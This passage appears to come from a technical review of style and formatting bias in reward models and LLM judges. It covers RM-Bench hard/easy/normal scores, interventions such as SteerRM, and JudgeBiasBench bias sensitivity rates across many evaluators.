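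Training on ties limits overcorrection. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) takes two answers to one question, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels the pair a tie. Neither answer is useful there, so differences in length or formatting shouldn't affect the scores, and the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. Other pairs differ in a real quality such as factual accuracy, which keeps the model sensitive to content. The method doesn't require developers to list the style cues in advance, and it raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%. But tie labels pull every bonus for length or formatting towards zero, including one that people share. If this training worked perfectly on the structured pairs, the reward model would pass the even-split test but fall about 40 points short of the human baseline.

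## Crossing style with correctness: the RM-Bench grid

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) varies style and correctness together to test whether a preference for style is strong enough to make an evaluator choose a wrong answer, which matched pairs can't show. Of the 36 trained preference models it lists, 26 chose the right answer less than half the time when the wrong one had the more elaborate style. Some newer models do much better, including a Bradley-Terry reward model that is right in 93.5% of such comparisons.

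### Nine comparisons for each prompt

RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts about general knowledge ("chat"), mathematics, code and safety, each with a right and a wrong answer. For the chat prompts, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and then inserted a factual error, following 23 examples of corrupted sentences, and human annotators checked both versions. For mathematics and code, the researchers sampled many answers from GPT-4o and used known solutions and automatic tests to pick one correct and one wrong answer. For safety, refusing is the wrong answer to prompts that only sound dangerous and the right answer to harmful ones. An uncensored Llama model wrote the wrong answers to the harmful prompts.

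GPT-4o tends to write long answers in Markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and bold text. The researchers kept these as the most elaborate versions, then had GPT-4o strip the Markdown to make a detailed plain version and summarise that to make a concise one. Comparing each of the three right answers with each of the three wrong ones gives nine comparisons per prompt. The *normal* score is the accuracy when both answers have the same style, the *easy* score when the right answer is more elaborate, and the *hard* score when the wrong answer is more elaborate.

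Suppose a reward model adds 1.0 for correctness, 1.5 for Markdown and nothing for detail. The table shows the right answer's reward minus the wrong answer's.

| Right answer | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed, plain | Wrong answer detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | +1.0 (normal) | +1.0 (hard) | −0.5 (hard) |
| Detailed, plain | +1.0 (easy) | +1.0 (normal) | −0.5 (hard) |
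| Detailed, Markdown | +2.5 (easy) | +2.5 (easy) | +1.0 (normal) |

The model gets seven of the nine comparisons right, for an average of 78%. Its easy and normal scores are 100%, but its hard score is 33%. An evaluator that ignored style and misjudged 22% of prompts would have the same average but a hard score of 78%. If detail added 1.2 as well, the first model's hard score would fall to zero, but its average would still be 67%.

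Liu and colleagues give a real example in which correctness affects the score even less. One answer to a question about Schrödinger's cat correctly says that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and another wrongly says it illustrates entanglement. A reward model called URM scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, a difference of 0.01. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

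This design doesn't require choosing between an even split and a human baseline, because even a reasonable preference for numbered lists rarely justifies picking a wrong answer.

### Results from 2024

Liu and colleagues tested Bradley-Terry, multi-head and DPO models, but no LLM judges or generative reward models. The next table shows a selection of results. ArmoRM's scores come from *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), which repeats the benchmark paper's scores for the other models that appear in both.

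| Evaluator | Kind | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward 8B | Bradley-Terry | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| OffsetBias-RM | Bradley-Terry | 84.6 | 72.2 | 50.2 | 69.0 |
| FsfairX | Bradley-Terry | 86.5 | 71.3 | 43.3 | 67.0 |
| Nemotron-340B | Multi-head | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| ArmoRM | Multi-head | 82.5 | 70.8 | 50.1 | 67.8 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | DPO | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
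| Tulu 2 13B | DPO | 86.9 | 66.7 | 37.7 | 63.8 |

Skywork-Reward had the highest average of the original 36 models, yet it scored 46.6% on hard comparisons, which is worse than guessing. That score weights four domains equally, and safety, which is much easier than the rest, raises it. The model's hard score was 93.4% on safety, where one answer refuses and the other doesn't, but 33.9% on chat, 30.7% on code and 28.4% on mathematics, an average of 31% across those three.

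The two multi-head models differ only modestly from the Bradley-Terry models. ArmoRM, which apparently shares its backbone with FsfairX, scored 7 points higher than FsfairX on hard comparisons and 4 points lower on easy ones. That fits its correction for verbosity, although it favored bold text slightly more than FsfairX did in the six-cue test.

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* treats multi-head models' low scores on easy comparisons as a weakness, and suggests that their verbosity and complexity heads penalise long correct answers. But any model that stops rewarding elaborate style will lose points on easy comparisons, where style had been helping it. The normal score better measures how well a model judges content. On that score, the two multi-head models got 71.4% and 70.8%, slightly below the seven single-score models in the same comparison, which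 ranged from 71.5% to 74.7%.

Separate heads also did not cleanly distinguish style from correctness. When Liu and colleagues plotted Nemotron's correctness scores against its verbosity scores, right and wrong answers formed distinct groups only in safety and largely overlapped in mathematics and code.

The DPO results allow a closer comparison of two kinds of evaluator because Liu and colleagues had pairs of 13-billion-parameter Tulu models trained on the same preference data. Each cell gives the easy, normal and hard scores.

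| Training data | Bradley-Terry | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 69.2 / 61.4 / 49.7 | 53.6 / 63.0 / 69.6 |
| StackExchange | 86.7 / 60.3 / 23.7 | 79.5 / 63.0 / 37.2 |
| Nectar | 61.5 / 55.5 / 45.4 | 86.7 / 64.3 / 25.4 |
| Arena votes | 87.0 / 54.2 / 15.5 | 82.8 / 60.2 / 29.5 |

The DPO model has the higher average on all four datasets, by 2 to 5 points, and Liu and colleagues conclude that DPO models show more potential as reward models. The advantage depends on dividing by the reference model's probabilities. Without that step, the DPO averages fall by 6 to 14 points. The results on style are less consistent. The DPO model's hard score is 14 to 20 points higher on three datasets but 20 points lower on Nectar. On HH-RLHF, the DPO model tends to score the less elaborate answer higher.

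Training data mattered at least as much as model type. Among the Bradley-Terry models, hard scores ranged from 49.7% for the one trained on HH-RLHF to 15.5% for the one trained on Arena's human votes. The Arena model was barely better than chance when the answers matched in style, so it had learned little beyond recognising elaborate answers.

Liu and colleagues also tested, on four assistants trained with PPO using different Tulu reward models, whether RM-Bench scores predict the results of training. The higher a reward model's hard score on chat, the less its assistant's benchmark results depended on length and Markdown. The correlation between RM-Bench scores and the assistants' performance on mathematics, code and safety tasks was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. With so few assistants, neither correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level.

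### Length and Markdown together

The grid's three styles differ in length and content as well as formatting. In the chat domain, the correct answers average 40 tokens (words or word fragments) in the concise version, 351 in the detailed plain version and 423 in Markdown. In the safety domain, removing the Markdown cut the average from 385 tokens to 172. Deleting symbols couldn't explain a drop that large, so the plain versions had evidently lost content too. In the Schrödinger example, the plain answer leaves out the Geiger counter and the poison, which the Markdown answer describes.

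The hard score averages three comparisons: one where the styles differ mainly in length, one where they differ mainly in Markdown, and one where they differ in both. To study Markdown by itself, a researcher could compare only correct plain-text answers with incorrect Markdown ones, ideally in the code domain, where the two versions differ in length by about 6%.

An experiment in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) suggests that length accounts for much of the effect. As a baseline, the paper used an existing correction that estimates how much of each reward is due to length and subtracts it. Correcting for length alone raised FsfairX's hard score from 49.8% to 80.1% and lowered its easy score from 88.4% to 59.6%, reversing the model's apparent preference for elaborate style.

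RM-Bench leaves out many other cues, including links, emojis and openings such as "Sure". Liu and colleagues mention a Tulu reward model that strongly preferred code with no accompanying explanation, a preference the grid doesn't measure. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the answers, so the scores may not apply to the styles of other assistants.

A perfect score on RM-Bench also would not show that an evaluator can recognise when style matters. An evaluator could do well by ignoring style, but it would then be a poor judge for a user who had asked for a particular style. *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow varied preferences, using 4,388 answers with controlled styles. The best of 24 models picked the preferred answer in 70.0% of pairs.

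### Newer models

A hard score can rise because an evaluator has become less susceptible to style, or because it has become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A simple model helps to separate the two. Suppose the evaluator's estimate of the right answer's advantage varies from pair to pair along a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 1, and a more elaborate style adds a fixed bonus $s$. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

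$$\text{easy} = \Phi(\mu + s), \qquad \text{normal} = \Phi(\mu), \qquad \text{hard} = \Phi(\mu - s),$$

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(\text{easy}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{hard})\big].$$

The published scores average over domains with very different accuracies, so these values of $s$ are only a rough guide. The table applies the formula to two scalar models from 2024 and to models from two 2025 papers, *Skywork-Reward-V2* and *RM-R1*. *RM-R1* trained generative reward models to reason in writing before giving a verdict.

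| Evaluator | Kind | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward 8B (2024) | Scalar | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 | 0.66 |
| INF-ORM 70B (2024) | Scalar | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 | 75.4 | 0.66 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | Scalar | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 74.4 | 0.59 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | Scalar | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 82.6 | 0.44 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 92.8 | 0.39 |
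| The same, with more data | Scalar | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 96.0 | 0.23 |
| RM-R1 7B | Generative | 75.9 | 73.1 | 68.1 | 72.4 | 0.12 |
| RM-R1 32B | Generative | 89.5 | 85.4 | 76.7 | 83.9 | 0.26 |

The Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2 model has the same size and base model as its 2024 predecessor, and its developers trained it with only the Bradley-Terry loss. The main change was the data, which grew from about 80,000 preference pairs to 26 million. The hard score rose from 46.6% to 86.5%, so low hard scores are not inherent in Bradley-Terry models.

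Much of that rise probably comes from better judgment of content. If the bonus had stayed at 0.66 while the normal score rose to 95.0%, the hard score would have reached about 84%. By the same estimate, RM-R1 32B is less susceptible to style than the Llama-based Skywork model trained on 26 million pairs, although its hard score is 10 points lower.

Reasoning before judging seems to help most when the evaluator can work out the answer itself. RM-R1 32B averaged 91.8% on mathematics, compared with 60.6% for the 2024 Skywork model. Its lead was much smaller on chat (74.2% against 69.5%), where spotting the error depends on knowing the fact. *Think Twice* (2025) had a 14-billion-parameter model reason in two turns, which brought its RM-Bench average to 85.9%.

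*Skywork-Reward-V2* gives only average scores for LLM judges, 73.1% for GPT-4o and 74.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. We can't tell from these averages how much style swayed the judges, because models with similar averages can have very different hard scores. RM-R1 7B has an average of 72.4% and a hard score of 68.1%, while the smallest Skywork-Reward-V2 model has an average of 74.4% and a hard score of 54.8%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also date from 2024, and current judges are much more capable.

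Small score differences between papers mean little, because published results for the same evaluator vary. INF-ORM's average is 75.4% in *Skywork-Reward-V2* and 70.9% in *Think Twice*. FsfairX's hard score is 43.3% in the original results and 49.8% in the later paper by Shinoda and colleagues.

### Finding and suppressing formatting inside a reward model

Developers can reduce a reward model's preference for style by changing its training data or loss. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead edits a finished reward model as it runs, finding the internal signals that respond to Markdown and switching them off.

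The researchers began with 500 matched pairs. For each pair, GPT-4.1 mini wrote an answer in Markdown, then removed the markup without changing any words. An automatic check confirmed that no markup remained, and the researchers inspected 50 pairs by hand. These pairs isolate formatting much better than the RM-Bench versions.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents a token as a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. Single numbers are hard to interpret because each contributes to many concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that rewrites the list as a much larger set of features, only a few dozen of which are active at once, and can then convert the features back. Sun and colleagues used existing autoencoders with 131,072 features per layer. For each feature $j$, they calculated

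$$\text{score}_j = \frac{\bar\mu_j}{\bar\sigma_j + \epsilon}.$$

Here $\bar\mu_j$ is the average increase in the feature's activity when the answer is in Markdown, and $\bar\sigma_j$ is how much that increase varies between pairs. Both are rescaled from 0 to 1, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A high score means the feature responds to Markdown strongly and consistently. The researchers selected the ten highest-scoring features, set them to zero whenever the reward model processed an answer, and converted the remaining features back into the usual representation.

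The table gives RM-Bench scores before and after this change for six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | 88.9 → 83.9 | 74.9 → 74.1 | 47.3 → 56.5 | 70.3 → 71.5 |
| QRM | 87.8 → 81.1 | 73.4 → 71.2 | 47.5 → 54.9 | 69.5 → 69.1 |
| URM | 83.9 → 78.3 | 73.7 → 73.0 | 53.7 → 61.0 | 70.5 → 70.8 |
| RewardBench 2, base | 85.5 → 81.3 | 73.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 54.4 | 69.9 → 69.2 |
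| RewardBench 2, instruct | 90.7 → 87.1 | 75.8 → 75.1 | 43.8 → 50.1 | 70.1 → 70.8 |
| Tulu 3 | 91.9 → 86.4 | 73.8 → 73.6 | 33.9 → 44.2 | 66.5 → 68.1 |

On average, the hard score rose by 7.3 points, the easy score fell by 5.1 and the normal score fell by 1.0. The easy score would be expected to fall after the removal of a cue that had pointed to the right answer, but the small fall in the normal score suggests slight damage to the judgment of content. The average gap between easy and hard scores shrank from 42 points to 30, so most of the preference for elaborate answers survived. Length probably explains part of what remains, because the two answers in each of the 500 pairs had the same wording and so could not be used to find features that respond to length.

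The method also works on a reward model with a different base, Gemma 2 2B, where it raised the hard score from 39.1% to 44.8% and lowered the easy score from 87.6% to 83.3%. Sun and colleagues also adapted it to politeness. Adding phrases such as "glad to help" to wrong answers lowered Skywork-Reward's accuracy on 200 mathematics and code items from 65.5% to 61.0%, and suppressing politeness features raised it to 66.0%.

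The size of the gain depends heavily on which features the procedure selects. Skywork-Reward's hard score rose by 9.2 points with 500 pairs but only 1.4 points with 100. With 1,000 pairs, nine of the ten features were the same as with 500, but the gain was 6.8 points.

A cruder method shows why the hard score needs to be read alongside the others. Sun and colleagues subtracted the average difference between the Markdown and plain representations from the representation of every answer. Skywork-Reward's hard score rose to 81.5%, but its easy score fell to 20.8% and its average to 52.1%, close to guessing. The subtraction had removed much of the content information and left a strong preference for the less elaborate answer.

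Most of the features that responded to Markdown were in layers 1 to 3. One activated on the double asterisks that mark bold text, and others on headings, list markers or code blocks. The researchers searched only layers 0 to 9 of the model's 32, because the autoencoders, which others had trained on the base model, reproduced the later layers poorly. So the search could have missed formatting signals in the later layers.

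Early layers may detect Markdown without being the source of the preference for it, since later layers turn those detections into a reward. Applying Skywork-Reward's ten features to the other five models supports this distinction. The hard score rose in all five, so the models share some detectors. But Tulu 3's easy score fell from 91.9% to 54.2% and its normal score from 73.8% to 63.4%, which suggests it also used those signals to judge content.

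Shinoda and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about location by studying individual neurons. Using 500 examples from RewardBench, they measured how closely the activity of neurons in every layer correlated with each of five cues: length, paragraph breaks, words repeated from the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. The neurons with the strongest correlations were mostly in the early layers of both models they examined. One exception was overlap with the prompt in FsfairX.

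To suppress the cues, they fixed the selected neurons at their median values for every answer. If $m^*$ stands for those medians, the reward model compares two answers by

$$r(x, y_1; m^*) - r(x, y_2; m^*),$$

so the selected neurons can no longer contribute a difference of their own. The intervention changed 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, and 0.085% of those in FsfairX. The next table compares it with a simple length penalty, which subtracts 0.001 from the reward for every character.

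| Reward model | Method | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
| GRM | Neuron intervention | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 | 68.6 |
| GRM | Length penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 | 68.9 |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX | Neuron intervention | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 71.2 |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 |

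Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that their method avoids the losses on easy comparisons that the length penalty causes. But it left the preference for elaborate answers nearly intact. GRM gained 1.9 points on hard comparisons, and FsfairX lost slightly. *SteerRM* gained 5.7 points on a closely related 2-billion-parameter model. Its use of matched pairs may partly explain the larger gain, since a neuron that tracks bold text across ordinary answers may be responding to something else that often appears with it.

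The intervention also had little effect on formatting when Shinoda and colleagues used the reward models to choose training data for an assistant. Gemma 2 9B's answers averaged 14.8 bold markers before this training, 21.2 after training on GRM's choices, and 20.1 after training on GRM's choices with the neuron intervention.

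## Testing prompted and trained evaluators under one protocol: JudgeBiasBench

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven LLM judges, four generative reward models and seven scalar reward models on the same set of pairs, called JudgeBiasBench. The original RM-Bench study tested no LLM judges, so it can't show whether style misleads prompted or trained evaluators more often. On JudgeBiasBench, the best scalar models were about as resistant to style bias as the best LLM judges, and the generative reward models were the least resistant as a group.

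### Putting the cue on the worse answer

For each of 12 biases, Zhou and colleagues drew 500 pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people chose the better of two answers. Seven biases concern how an answer is written. The other five concern the order of the answers, a reported majority opinion, a phrase suggesting second thoughts, the writer's stated gender, and the writer's stated race. For every bias except length, they used only pairs in which the worse answer was at most twice as long as the better one.

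For the seven biases about writing, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers, weakening or removing the cue in the better one and adding it to the worse one. The paper illustrates this with a question about whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger. In the citation test, the wrong answer cites an invented book called *Principles of Numeric Hierarchy*. In the formatting test, it has a bold heading and conclusion, and in the assertiveness test, it begins with "Undoubtedly".

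A rewrite can accidentally improve the worse answer. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a user writes "I want to argue with you". The better answer offers a respectful debate, but adding formatting turned the worse one into an informative guide to arguing well. To remove such cases from the benchmark, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the edited answers and kept a pair only if Gemini agreed with the original human choice. This left 304 of the 500 pairs for formatting, 291 for length and between 295 and 397 for the other style cues in the results below.

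### The bias sensitivity rate

Each evaluator judges every pair before and after the edit. The *bias sensitivity rate* is the share of initially correct verdicts that become wrong:

$$\text{BSR} = \frac{\text{pairs judged correctly before the edit and wrongly after it}}{\text{pairs judged correctly before the edit}}.$$

Suppose an evaluator is right on 80 of 100 original pairs. After the edits, it is wrong on 20 of those 80 and right on 5 of the 20 it had misjudged. Its bias sensitivity rate is 20/80, or 25%. Its accuracy falls by only 15 points, from 80% to 65%, because accuracy also counts the five corrected verdicts.

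The denominator includes only pairs the evaluator judged correctly before the edits, which is meant to separate bias from lack of knowledge. An evaluator that doesn't know enough to spot an error will often misjudge the original pair, which excludes it. But pairs it guessed correctly are still included. If an evaluator knows the answer to 60 pairs and guesses on the other 40, it will be right on about 80. If it guesses again after the edits, it will get about 10 of its 20 lucky guesses wrong, so its measured bias rate will be about 12.5% even if it has no preference for the cue.

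### Results for six style cues

The table gives bias sensitivity rates in per cent. A lower rate means more resistance to the cue. The last column shows the average of the six rates.

| Evaluator | Kind | Length | Citations | Formatting | Assertiveness | Sycophancy | Sentiment | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Instruct | LLM judge | 13.0 | 5.8 | 12.2 | 9.0 | 11.9 | 3.0 | 9.2 |
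| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | LLM judge | 11.2 | 3.1 | 22.1 | 5.9 | 8.1 | 5.5 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | LLM judge | 22.5 | 10.6 | 17.6 | 11.6 | 9.2 | 6.7 | 13.0 |
| o4-mini | LLM judge | 30.5 | 5.6 | 13.7 | 10.3 | 14.8 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | LLM judge | 41.2 | 12.9 | 22.4 | 17.7 | 26.9 | 10.6 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | LLM judge | 36.2 | 20.9 | 42.2 | 23.3 | 27.6 | 12.3 | 27.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | LLM judge | 66.0 | 28.2 | 41.1 | 35.3 | 39.7 | 22.3 | 38.8 |
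| Selene Mini 8B | Generative | 23.9 | 21.6 | 47.9 | 43.8 | 30.0 | 20.6 | 31.3 |
| JudgeLM 7B | Generative | 59.1 | 28.9 | 35.9 | 26.3 | 38.8 | 23.9 | 35.5 |
| Auto-J 13B | Generative | 73.8 | 42.4 | 61.9 | 45.5 | 50.3 | 32.7 | 51.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | Generative | 51.2 | 62.5 | 53.2 | 68.4 | 45.4 | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | Scalar | 12.5 | 3.5 | 22.2 | 7.0 | 10.5 | 6.5 | 10.4 |
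| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar | 15.5 | 3.6 | 20.4 | 6.3 | 13.7 | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2 8B | Scalar | 22.2 | 6.6 | 46.8 | 21.6 | 13.6 | 14.9 | 21.0 |
| RewardBench 2, instruct | Scalar | 38.2 | 6.3 | 35.2 | 20.7 | 19.8 | 8.6 | 21.5 |
| RewardBench 2, base | Scalar | 31.8 | 11.7 | 38.4 | 20.6 | 18.8 | 9.3 | 21.8 |
| Tulu 3 | Scalar | 30.8 | 9.8 | 40.4 | 18.6 | 20.5 | 12.4 | 22.1 |
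| GRM 8B | Scalar | 21.4 | 12.4 | 50.2 | 28.1 | 16.6 | 12.4 | 23.5 |

The seven LLM judges average 19.0% on these cues and the seven scalar models 18.7%, but rates vary much more within each group. Formatting produced the highest rate for every scalar model except one of the RewardBench 2 models, whose rate was slightly higher for length. Among the LLM judges, length produced the highest rate for o4-mini and Qwen3 8B, and formatting did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

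The formatting rates were measured on 304 pairs. If an evaluator judges about three quarters of the original pairs correctly, a rate near 20% has a margin of error of roughly 5 points either way. The difference between Claude's 22.1% and the Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2's 20.4% is therefore too small to be meaningful. The older scalar models have rates of 35% to 50%, and the gap between them and these newer models is far too large to be due to chance.

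Zhou and colleagues' overall scores aren't comparable between scalar and generative evaluators. The overall score covers all 12 biases for evaluators that write a verdict but only nine for scalar models, which can't respond to the order of the answers or to text placed between them. On the nine biases tested on both, Kimi K2 does better than the Llama-based Skywork model, averaging 9.6% against 12.0%, though its overall rate is worse, at 12.4% against 11.4%.

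### Chance reversals and shrinking margins

For the scalar models, Zhou and colleagues also report 95% confidence intervals, verdicts that changed in each direction, and the average margin by which the better answer outscored the worse one. The next table gives these figures for four of these models, pooled over the nine biases.

| Reward model | BSR (95% interval) | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Margin before | Margin after |
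|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, base | 26.6 (24.9–28.4) | 639 | 182 | 2.64 | 1.44 |
| RewardBench 2, instruct | 23.3 (21.7–25.0) | 588 | 161 | 1.44 | 0.92 |
| Tulu 3 | 25.0 (23.3–26.8) | 614 | 227 | 1.83 | 1.10 |
| GRM 8B | 23.0 (21.4–24.7) | 552 | 220 | 3.77 | 2.06 |

After the edits, between 2.5 and 3.7 times as many verdicts changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Chance can't explain this gap, because random noise in the scores would have changed about as many verdicts in each direction. But noise still inflates the bias sensitivity rate. The base model misjudged 623 of the 3,004 original pairs, and 182 of those verdicts became right even though the edits favoured the wrong answer. Its accuracy fell by only 15 points, from 79% to 64%, although its bias sensitivity rate was 26.6%.

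The margins show that the edits also had an effect where the verdict didn't change. Tulu 3's average margin fell from 1.83 to 1.10. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a margin of 1.83 on a single pair gives an 86% probability of a correct preference, and a margin of 1.10 gives 75%. For the style cues, each fall combines the effects of removing the cue from the better answer and adding it to the worse one.

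### Prompted judges and generative reward models

Zhou and colleagues conclude that prompted general-purpose models resist bias better than models fine-tuned to judge, and suggest that current fine-tuning may encourage reliance on superficial signals. The table seems to support this conclusion, but three of the four generative reward models date from 2023 and 2024, and all four are small, so comparing Prometheus 2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet is weak evidence about the effect of fine-tuning.

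In two better comparisons from the paper, the fine-tuned model was less easily swayed. Selene Mini, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, had an overall rate of 23.9%, compared with 31.6% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct prompted as a judge. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B to write verdicts, using ordinary preference data with no special treatment of bias, its rate fell from 26.9% to 20.7%.

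Training doesn't reliably make judges more accurate either. *JudgePanel* (2026) found that specialised judges, including two with 70 billion parameters, did not consistently beat general models on four accuracy benchmarks.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a scalar model from Qwen2.5 7B on ordinary preference data. It was more distorted than the same base model prompted as a judge, with a rate of 33.3% over the nine shared biases compared with an average of 25.5%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the scalar version scored 31.2% and the prompted version 31.6%, but the prompted figure covers all 12 biases.

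### Why LLM judges look better than they did in 2024

GPT-4 Turbo had the second-strongest preferences of the seven evaluators in the six-cue test, but the larger recent LLM judges are among the least affected on JudgeBiasBench. These results aren't directly comparable because JudgeBiasBench didn't include GPT-4 Turbo and the two tests differed in several other ways.

Part of the explanation is that newer LLM judges are less biased. On formatting, GPT-3.5 Turbo reversed 41.1% of its correct verdicts, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Kimi K2 reversed between 12% and 22%. Those four also differ from GPT-3.5 Turbo in size and training, so the improvement can't be attributed to any single cause.

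Zhou and colleagues credit some of it to reasoning before the verdict, which Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini do. But Kimi K2 Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model, has the lowest rate on formatting and the lowest average in the table. In their training experiment, a judge first trained to give only verdicts ended with a rate of 14.3%, while judges first trained to imitate written reasoning ended between 10.8% and 14.1%, depending on which model had written the reasoning. Reasoning may help a little, but the benefit varies.

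The evidence that reasoning improves accuracy is much stronger. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, compared one 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without reasoning on JudgeBench, where one of two answers to a difficult question is objectively correct. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 65.6% to 84.0%. As with RM-Bench's hard score, a judge can score higher by judging content better, even if its formatting preferences haven't changed.

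Subramanian also ran 14 decision models, which return probabilities without writing any text, on RM-Bench. When the wrong answer was more elaborate, Jev 1.14 lost 12.9 points, close to the 11.3 that GPT-5.6 lost without reasoning, and the other 13 decision models lost between 15.0 and 33.1. So style can affect models very differently even when they give their verdicts in the same way.

For scalar models, better preference data seems to matter most. The Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2 differs from Skywork-Reward v0.2 mainly in its data, and its rate was much lower on formatting (20.4% against 46.8%) and assertiveness (6.3% against 21.6%). The new data didn't help on sycophancy, where both models' rates were about 13.6%.

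JudgeBiasBench also differs from the six-cue test in that the cue has to outweigh a difference in quality. A judge with a low bias sensitivity rate can therefore still strongly prefer formatted answers when the alternatives are equally good. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that four of five recent LLM judges preferred the Markdown version in 73% to 97% of pairs with identical content, while two people did so 57% of the time on average.

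*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on newer LLM judges, adding the cue to wrong answers and removing it from correct ones. When a clearly wrong mathematical solution had professional formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the correct answer in 97.6% of pairs. The open models gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B did so in 95.2% and 91.2%.

Invented citations seemed to mislead the judges much more often, with accuracy at 78.8% for Claude, 71.2% for gpt-oss and 51.0% for Gemma. But these questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and Yin and colleagues don't report how often the judges were right before the edits. Some errors may therefore reflect a lack of knowledge, which is the problem the bias sensitivity rate was designed to address. A lack of knowledge can't explain all of them, because 62 of Claude's 106 errors disappeared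 when the prompt warned it about appeals to authority.

### How Gemini and the one-sided design shape the results

Zhou and colleagues discarded any pair in which a cue fooled Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro would therefore score close to 0% if it repeated its verdicts on the remaining pairs, and judges that tend to give similar verdicts would also benefit. Other strong LLM judges may well resemble Gemini more than an 8-billion-parameter scalar model does, so the filter could favour them in the comparison.

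Gemini 2.0 Flash's rewriting may also affect the results. *One Bias After Another* warns that reward models can favour the phrasing of model families common in their training data. In an edited pair, both answers have passed through Gemini, so some of this effect should cancel out. It doesn't cancel when the edited pair is compared with the original pair, which Gemini had not rewritten.

Two doctoral students checked 100 of the filtered pairs. They judged that Gemini had added the intended cue in 95% of them and had left the better response still better in 97%. Formatting edits had the lowest rate on the second check, changing which response was better in two of 16 pairs. If that rate were typical, an evaluator that judged substance perfectly would reverse about 12.5% of its verdicts on formatting, close to the rates for Kimi K2 and o4-mini. With only 16 pairs, the true share of formatting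 edits that change which response is better could be anywhere from about 2% to 38%.

Another weakness is that the cue always accompanies the worse answer, so JudgeBiasBench in effect measures only the equivalent of RM-Bench's hard score. An evaluator that penalizes citations or emotional language would score well, even if it also rejected good answers that contained them.

Some cues can make a judge favor an answer less. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) added cues to answers and recorded how the verdicts changed. When an invented citation changed a verdict, the change went against the answer containing it 89% of the time. For emotional rewrites, the figure was 97%. Citations and sentiment also produced some of the lowest rates on JudgeBiasBench, possibly in part because judges penalize those cues.

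### Training evaluators to resist the cues

Zhou and colleagues next trained evaluators on examples in which a flawed answer had an attractive style. For each ordinary preference pair, GPT-4o wrote more answers that looked plausible but contained a subtle error and emphasised one of the cues. GPT-4o then checked that the original preferred answer was still better than the new ones, and this check removed 11.9% of the examples. For order and context biases, the researchers instead changed how the pair was presented.

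JudgeBiasBench trained generative judges in two stages. The model was first trained to imitate GPT-4o's written reasoning on 100 examples per bias. It was then trained by reinforcement learning with GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and a penalty of 0.5 for a badly formatted response.

For scalar models, they used a contrastive loss that compares the preferred answer with several rejected ones at once:

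$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{r_c/\tau}}{e^{r_c/\tau} + e^{r_r/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{r_i/\tau}}.$$

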